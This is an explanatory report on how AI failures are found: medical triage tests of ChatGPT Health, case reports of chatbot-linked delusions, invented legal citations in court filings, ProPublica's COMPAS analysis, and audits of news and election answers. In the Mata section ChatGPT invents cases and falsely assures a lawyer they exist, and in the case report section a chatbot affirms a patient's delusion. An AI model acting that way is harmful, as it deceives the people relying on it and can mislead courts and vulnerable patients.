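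None of these studies measured whether the alerts saved lives. An alert that is right one time in five could be useful if a nurse can check the patient in two minutes, but a nuisance if it interrupts a doctor every hour. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each hospital to test the model locally and plan how staff will handle false alarms. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the older version, four years after the Michigan study.

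### Written cases for ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers the public's health questions, on 7 January 2026. Hospitals had been able to test Epic's model because they held the patients' records, but outside researchers have no such records for people who consult a chatbot at home. When *Nature Medicine* asked a team at Mount Sinai for data on how people actually used the product, the team replied that none were available, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026). The team had used written cases instead, which was also much faster. They collected all the chatbot's responses between 9 and 11 January, and the journal published the study on 23 February.

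In Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the subject is triage in the medical sense, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios and gave each a version with only symptoms and history and another with added findings, such as laboratory results. This made 60 cases. Three physicians, all of them authors of the study, independently chose the right level of care for each:

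- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for some time in the next few weeks
- C: get a medical appointment in the next day or two
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

The physicians agreed closely. They accepted a single level as correct for half of the cases and two neighbouring levels for the other half.

The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether someone had offered a misleading opinion such as "it's nothing serious", and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example because of insurance. Each detail had two settings, which gave 16 combinations. Testing 60 cases under each combination produced 960 responses.

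ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the physicians had. This was the result that made headlines. It also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of cases that patients could have managed at home, although it sent none of these to the emergency department. When two levels of care were acceptable, it chose one of them or something more urgent 96% of the time. A misleading opinion from a friend or relative made it more likely to change its advice in these borderline cases. Race and sex had no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule one out.

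The 52% comes from only 64 of the 960 responses, 33 of which were too low. These 64 responses covered the four cases that were clear emergencies, each tested under 16 conditions. The four cases involved two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 responses that were too low. In one of the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health detected that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, a sign of inadequate breathing, but concluded that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

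One of the journal's reviewers raised this concern before publication, and also doubted whether the product had really been tested 960 times, since most variations made little difference. During the review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. The study therefore found a serious weakness in a few cases, but it did not establish that the product misses half of all emergencies, because the cases were not sampled from the emergencies people bring to it.

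A less publicised but possibly more important result concerns the banner that ChatGPT Health can show to direct people in crisis to a suicide helpline. In one case, a 27-year-old patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. When the researchers tested more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

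### OpenAI's reply and a second test

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), a spokesperson said that real conversations often include follow-up questions, which can change the risk assessment. The company also noted that access was still limited, with a waiting list.

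The prompts were unlike a normal conversation. They told the model to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first, and state its confidence. A reviewer had suggested letting it answer freely and sorting the answers afterwards. The researchers kept the fixed format because it made the answers easy to compare, and listed it as a limitation. They also argued that their tidy descriptions probably made the task easier, since real patients leave things out.

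Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they put the same 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompts first. Then they had the cases rewritten as a patient might describe them, and asked the models for either an ordinary written answer or a single letter. A physician checked the rewrites.

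The table shows how often each system sent the four emergency cases to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran all 16 conditions, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only the basic version of each case, twice per model. Two numbers appear where the two AI judges that sorted the written answers disagreed.

| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, written answer | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
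|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asthma, with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Share under-triaged | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The format clearly affects the score, but written answers made the score worse, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest. This is partly because of how the judges sorted the answers. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation, so they often counted this as C, even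 though a patient who followed the advice might well reach the emergency department within the hour.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the 52% depends on the format, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with findings to the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 responses. The prompt alone therefore can't explain that failure. The product may have used a weaker model, or its settings may have made it less likely to send people to hospital.

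They also suggest that a fairer comparison for their 17% is ChatGPT Health's error rate on the basic version of the four emergency cases, where it got one wrong (25%). But that rate is based on one response per case, and one of the three correct answers was probably luck. For asthma with symptoms only, the basic version was the only one of 16 conditions in which ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department.

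A stronger criticism is that the physician who audited the second study did not think the asthma patients clearly needed emergency care. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the ketoacidosis patient in 5 of 32 responses (16%). But three physicians had consulted clinical guidelines and agreed that the asthma patients needed emergency care, and one physician's dissent does not overturn that. It does show that the correct answer to a written case depends on professional judgement, while whether a real patient develops ketoacidosis does not.

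The critics also had to correct their own paper. In an earlier version, Fraile Navarro and two colleagues used 17 cases that language models had written under a physician's direction, and the tested models scored 6.4 percentage points higher with natural messages than with the exam-style prompt. The paper's title then attributed the problem to the format and "not model capability". When the team repeated the test on the original study's cases, written answers to natural messages scored 3.1 points lower than answers to the exam-style prompt. They withdrew the general claim and changed the title to "not only model capability".

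Neither study let the models ask a question and receive an answer, so neither tested OpenAI's main point. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British trial that did, although with different chatbots. Researchers gave 1,298 adults written medical scenarios and had some of them consult one of three chatbots. The chatbots named the right condition 95% of the time when the researchers entered the full scenarios, but 34% of the time when participants described them in conversation. The share of correct advice on what to do fell from 56% to 44%. People using a search engine did about as well as those using a chatbot.

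That suggests a real conversation will not necessarily correct a poor first answer. Participants often left out details that the chatbots needed, and the chatbots did not draw them out. Newer models may be better at asking. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care. Physicians compared its answers with those of older models and other physicians, and found that it missed fewer warning signs and failed less often to ask for necessary information. The evaluation was internal, and OpenAI did not report results on the Mount Sinai cases or say whether the crisis banner had become more consistent.

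### Case reports on chatbots and delusions

Both methods require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A *case report*, in which clinicians describe one patient's illness and treatment in detail, can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a 2023 editorial that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of touch with reality. Clinicians later described patients who seemed to fit this hypothesis.

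One such report, *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The psychiatrists could read her conversations, in which the chatbot had encouraged the idea and reassured her she was not crazy. But she had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis.

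A report like this can show that something has happened at least once and in what order events occurred. It can also give other doctors a reason to ask about chatbot use when they see a patient with new delusions. If several clinicians then report similar cases, researchers have grounds for a larger study.

A case report can't show that a chatbot caused a patient's illness, because no one knows what would have happened to the same patient without it. Someone who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot for hours because of the illness. Case reports also can't show how often such illness occurs among chatbot users, because doctors write up striking patients, journals prefer unusual ones, and nobody publishes a report about a person who used a chatbot and stayed well.

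With so many people using chatbots, some are certain to develop psychosis or mania by coincidence while using one. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 people. That is enough to justify concern, but the figure includes people who were already ill, and it can't be used to tell whether chatbots made anyone worse. To find out, researchers would need to follow people over time and compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who use them less or not at all, while accounting for sleep, drugs and earlier illness.

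Transcripts can show that a chatbot is flawed even when they can't show that it harmed a patient. If a chatbot tells a patient that her dead brother is speaking through it, that is a flaw, because the developer presumably did not intend its product to confirm delusions. A psychiatrist with the transcript can therefore report the flaw to the developer immediately, without waiting for proof that it caused harm.

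## How lawyers and courts find invented citations

Whether a court decision exists is a question of fact, whereas physicians can disagree about the right advice for a written case. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A citation normally gives the volume and page where the decision appears, so anyone with a good legal database can look it up in minutes. Opposing lawyers have a reason to check, because exposing a false citation weakens the other side's argument. They have also worked out that they can ask to be paid for the time they spend contesting AI-tainted motions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. If nobody can find a case, the judge can order the lawyer who cited it to produce a copy.

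Scientific references are just as easy to look up, but reviewers gain little from checking them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight to New York. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how the case went wrong.

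In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had stopped the clock. Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and the firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. He therefore turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He asked it for cases that supported the argument, then for more, and ChatGPT made them up. The rest happened within four months:

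- 1 March: Peter LoDuca, a colleague, signed and filed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca had read it for style and had not looked up any of the cases.
- 15 March: Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven. The court then searched for the cases itself and could not find several of them.
- 11 and 12 April: Judge Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.
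- 25 April: LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of eight, which Schwartz had put together, and said he could not find the ninth.
- 4 May: Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him.
- 25 May: Schwartz admitted for the first time that ChatGPT had invented cases in the brief.
- 22 June: After a hearing, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

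One of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint by a different man who had missed a flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The clerk of the court that had supposedly issued the decision confirmed it was fake, and its case number belonged to another lawsuit. Schwartz had searched for the full decision but could not find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case existed and was available on the major legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

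Avianca's lawyers exposed the invented citations in two weeks, but nobody admitted where they came from for another ten weeks. Judge Castel found that both of the plaintiff's lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

### A 2026 case with real citations

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the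 court again.

Brinsa notes that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

The admission came much faster than in *Mata*, but the error was harder to find. The cases were real and a quick search would have found them, so the defendants had to read them to see that they didn't support the argument. This kind of error may be becoming the most common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

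Software is also better at catching the crude errors. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents with access to legal databases to find them. Nearly all the models found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched case names. The most thorough agent, which used GPT-5, found 84% of all errors but only 53% of the wrong page references, and only 41% of its warnings were right. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 found 63% of all errors, and 76% of its warnings were right. Half of the excerpts contained planted errors. Errors are rarer in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the warnings would be false, as with the sepsis alerts.

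Looking up a case in minutes also requires access to it. The official American system charges by the page, commercial services can charge up to $100 per query, and the free alternative, CourtListener, is incomplete. When genuine citations were missing from CourtListener, one of the weaker models flagged 66% of them as false. In Canada, where a free public database covers all the courts, one tribunal said that checking a citation takes only "a simple search".

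Opposing lawyers don't always check citations either. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, describes a case in which both sides had relied on AI. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reports that a Georgia trial judge ruled for a party whose citations were apparently fake, and an appeals court vacated the order. Some judges now also criticise the opposing lawyers, according to an ABA Journal article reposted by Currier (2026).

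### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, runs the largest collection of such cases described in these studies and news reports. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, writes that he began it in April 2025 after noticing, while teaching, how little data there was on legal hallucinations. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

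Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where a judge discussed AI use without confirming it. Each entry lists the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool if anyone identified it, the kind of error and the penalty. The database covers this one kind of failure in depth, while the AI Incident Database accepts all kinds.

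The table combines Charlotin's and Robert's figures with earlier and intermediate counts from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court cases*, Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) and the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---:|
| About May 2025 | 129 |
| January 2026 | 719 |
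| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Quarterly figures show the trend better than a running total, which can only go up. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of the decline is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only 719 cases in January, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of those older cases later. If recent decisions take as long to reach him, the figures for the third and fourth quarters will also grow.

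*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an analysis of the database by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, found that people representing themselves account for most American cases. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this finding in October 2025. Liu and colleagues add that the share of self-represented people has risen every year. Both lawyers and self-represented people had most often used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

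The database has no column for who noticed the errors, so that is harder to determine. The opposing side noticed them in *Mata* and *Leiske*, and the judge did in other cases. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a judge who searched for a case that a government lawyer had cited, found nothing under that name, and concluded that AI had probably produced it. Finding out whether opponents or judges catch more of the errors would require reading the decisions one by one, and some judges may not explain how the error was discovered.

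### What the count leaves out

A false citation enters the database only if someone catches it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If the parties settle first, or the judge ignores the citation and rules on other grounds, the court may never write about it. Bad citations in contracts, letters and advice to clients may never come before a judge.

Coverage also varies by country. Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 in October, and Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. Counts depend on the rules for inclusion too. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 for the United Kingdom by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

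The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of filings that people wrote with AI, which is needed to calculate an error rate. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Social Science Space likewise describes the 719 cases as a tiny share of American litigation, but adds that invented law is dangerous because of the cases that go undetected.

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes a study that ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The detector flagged 1% of complaints from 2023, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. If AI use kept growing at a similar pace while the number of hallucination cases levelled off, the error rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen. But detectors make mistakes, and complaints usually cite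 less case law than briefs, where most fake citations appear.

### Tests of legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent invented citations with *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a collection of legal documents, then a language model writes an answer from the results. By 2024 Casetext was advertising this as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis was promising "hallucination-free" legal citations.

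*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford study, tested those promises. It was the first preregistered evaluation of such tools, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting results. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, less often than GPT-4 but far more often than the advertising suggested. The results are now more than two years old and can't be used to judge the current products.

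beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises Charlotin's comparison of the vendors' past and present advertising claims. He found that most had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly. It is unclear how much the Stanford study influenced this, and more careful advertising doesn't mean that the tools improved.

Users still run into subtler errors. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants often cite real cases for principles those cases don't contain. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings conceded that some legal claims came from Westlaw's AI and that nobody had checked them.

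For a newer test, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems by combining two search methods with four language models, rather than using commercial products. They asked the systems 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code, and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any claim that the reference evidence did not support. The best system, which used GPT-5, hallucinated in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code, and the highest rate in the test was 48%.

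The 8% may be too low. The researchers also made a stricter count of only the claims that the evidence contradicted. This count should never be higher than the first, but it was 16.6% for the same system and civil code questions. Questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written from a citizen's, which fits the earlier argument that people without lawyers write the riskiest prompts.

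### What reaches the developer

A court has power over the people who appear before it, and the company that made the chatbot is normally not one of them. Castel ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to write to their client and to six judges, but not to OpenAI. OpenAI could still have learned a good deal from the case, because Schwartz filed his prompts and ChatGPT's answers with the court. Anyone could have used them to try to reproduce the failure.

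Many cases offer much less detail. Of the five entries in Charlotin's database from 14 April to 22 June 2023, two name ChatGPT and three don't identify a tool. A developer who doesn't know the model or the prompt can do little with such a case except count it. People who find invented citations have little reason to add these details, because the opposing lawyer has already won the point and bug bounties often exclude hallucinations.

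Judges quote fake citations when they write about them, so legal publishers label these decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Lexis was introducing a notice for decisions with "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". Westlaw had also changed the wording of its notice, which a librarian discovered only when a search alert stopped working. These labels help keep later readers from mistaking the fakes for law, but they don't repair the model that invented them.

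### Whether sanctions reduce the errors

Above the Law blames practitioners, not AI tools, for fake cases in court filings. Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw and its AI tools, calls the errors "easily avoidable" if lawyers verify their work. This is hard to dispute for any single filing. Schwartz, for example, had already failed to find *Varghese* before he submitted an excerpt of it to the court.

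But punishment has not clearly deterred lawyers from citing fake cases. The number of cases grew for years after *Mata*, and Liu and colleagues quote a judge who wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Fines have risen, and Bloomberg Government reported that a federal court in Oregon imposed one of $15,500. Even a fine may not stop the person who receives it. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal, *LeTennier*, in which a lawyer cited 23 fake cases, many of them after learning of the problem, and told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The lawyer also paid a $5,000 fine for the fake citations.

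This doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect, because AI use was also growing and there might have been even more cases without them. The fall in 2026 doesn't settle whether sanctions work, because models improved, fines rose and courts adopted new rules over the same period. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that California, for example, now requires its courts to have AI policies that address hallucinated output. Comparing similar courts with heavy and light penalties would be more informative.

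Sanctions are likely to work worst on people who represent themselves, who are the largest group. They often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, they usually have no access to a commercial database to check citations, and many will never file another lawsuit. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend free access to case law, automated checking and guidance written for these users.

There is also little sign that the court record led to steady improvement in the models, at least up to the end of 2025. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The share rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025, after courts had written hundreds of decisions about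 invented citations. If each citation is equally likely to be false and the errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one fake at the GPT-4o rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

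## How journalists, users and hobbyists find failures

Journalists must decide which system to test and what would count as a failure, because they have no stake in any one output, unlike a lawyer checking citations that a case may depend on. Users and hobbyists usually plan less and post odd answers online when they notice them.

Journalists usually investigate in four steps. They obtain a system's outputs, either by requesting official records or by questioning the system many times. They compare the outputs with known facts, such as the date of an election. They ask the company for comment, and then they publish. Asking for comment is a little like coordinated disclosure, because the company hears about the problem before the public does, but reporters normally give it only enough time to reply and don't wait for it to fix the fault.

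### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived in jail, and the software turned the answers into scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared defendants' COMPAS scores with what the defendants later did. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains their work step by step. The journalists chose Broward County, Florida, because it was large and the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them with criminal records by name and date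 of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors.

For the known truth, the team used whether police arrested the person for a new offence within two years. It took this period from a guide by Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, so Northpointe could hardly object to it. The team counted any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The main results cover 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white:

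| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated medium or high risk (*false positive rate*) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk (*false negative rate*) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share arrested again (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

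Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated medium or high risk. ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get such a rating than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records. This estimate is less reliable than the table's figures. Northpointe kept its formula secret, so the journalists had to make assumptions about how age and past crimes affected the score.

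COMPAS was not very accurate for anyone. Only 20% of its predictions of violent crime came true. It ranked pairs of defendants by risk correctly 63.6% of the time, about as well as Epic's first sepsis model ranked patients. Northpointe had reported 68% in its own study and described 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

Northpointe disputed the analysis in a letter to ProPublica, criticising the method and defending the accuracy of its test. In a longer response, it argued that a fair tool is one whose ratings mean the same thing for Black and white defendants. By that standard COMPAS did fairly well, since police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants it had rated medium or high risk. Some critics also thought that ProPublica had set the threshold for a risky score too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*,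 found that large differences in the error rates remained when only scores above 7 counted as risky.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found one important mistake in ProPublica's two-year data. The journalists had dropped people who had not reoffended if they could not follow them for two full years, but had kept reoffenders whom they could not follow for that long. This made reoffending look more common than it was and raised the positive predictive values. It should not affect the false positive rates, which cover only people whom police did not arrest again, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. Barenstein could find the mistake only because ProPublica had published its data.

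### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe and ProPublica were using different measures of fairness. Chouldechova proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose ratings mean the same for both can't also have equal error rates, unless it makes no mistakes. The proof rests on a formula that links the measures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

p is the *base rate*, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The share of the group that the tool correctly flags is p × (1 − FNR). Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the share it wrongly flags. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the FPR. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too.

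Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and the tool catches 60% of reoffenders in both. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Other people flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Positive predictive value | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 160 of 600 (27%) |

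Northpointe could call this tool fair because 60% of the people it flags in each group would reoffend. ProPublica could call it unfair because people who would not reoffend are one and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The maker could raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, to match group A's, by flagging 80 more people who would not reoffend. But then only 240 of the 480 people flagged in group B, or 50%, would reoffend.

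Base rates also explain most of the actual gap in false positive rates, which were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If white defendants had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as Black defendants but kept their own base rate of 39%, the formula would give them a false positive rate of 27%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required that a given score mean the same risk in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that non-reoffenders also have the same average score in each group. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The result also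 applies when people assign the scores, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's estimate would not remove the conflict.

The mathematics doesn't determine which measure a court should use. A judge who wants to know what a score means has reason to prefer Northpointe's measure. A defendant who would not reoffend but may stay in jail because of a high score has reason to care about the false positive rate. The base rates are also open to dispute, because they count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference between the groups' rates comes from policing.

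ProPublica found a real pattern that mattered to defendants, but it did not show that Northpointe could remove it without a trade-off. Whether the pattern is a flaw depends on which policy COMPAS was supposed to follow.

### How AI assistants answer questions about the news

Anyone can question a chatbot without filing a records request, but testing one requires people who know the right answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, relied on journalists for its study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news and current affairs.

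The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers about news. Poor sourcing, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster, was the most common cause and affected 31% of answers. Major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated facts, appeared in 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Most of the significant issues were not false statements, so that headline is easy to misread. Including minor problems, 81% of answers had an issue, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

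Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers and significant sourcing issues in 72%, while the others were all below 25% on sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35% with significant issues, so the overall figure of 45% doesn't describe any of the four products well.

The study repeated a smaller one that the BBC had published in February 2025, and found progress in some areas. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. This would be useful because the published results are more than a year old and the companies have since replaced many of their models.

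The broadcasters were well placed to notice when an assistant misreported their own stories, but they also had an interest in the result because they compete with AI assistants for audiences. In the same press release, the EBU said that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism. Their interest matters for a category like "significant issue", which depends on judgement, but it isn't a reason to reject the figures.

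### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

Checking a chatbot's answers about voting rules takes less judgement, because election offices publish the deadlines and the list of candidates. Several groups tested chatbots with such questions before the American midterm elections of November 2026.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test that the firm Dewey Digital ran for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the questions would resemble what voters ask. By late October, they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

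In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven systems gave equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7% wrong or outdated.

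Companies sometimes object that tests like this one are unrealistic. In early 2024, election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University to question five language models, and rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a false answer from Meta's model that Californians could vote by text message. PBS reported that Meta dismissed the findings as "meaningless" because the test did not mirror normal use of a chatbot. OpenAI later objected to the ChatGPT Health study on similar grounds. The objection can be correct, but the company is best placed to answer it, because it can run the same questions on the finished product and publish the results.

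Anthropic, which makes Claude, had run its own test before the midterms, using more than 600 prompts. Its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of them, respectively. The company concluded that users were consistently getting up-to-date information. But these figures measure how often the models searched, not how often their answers were right, and a search can return an unreliable page.

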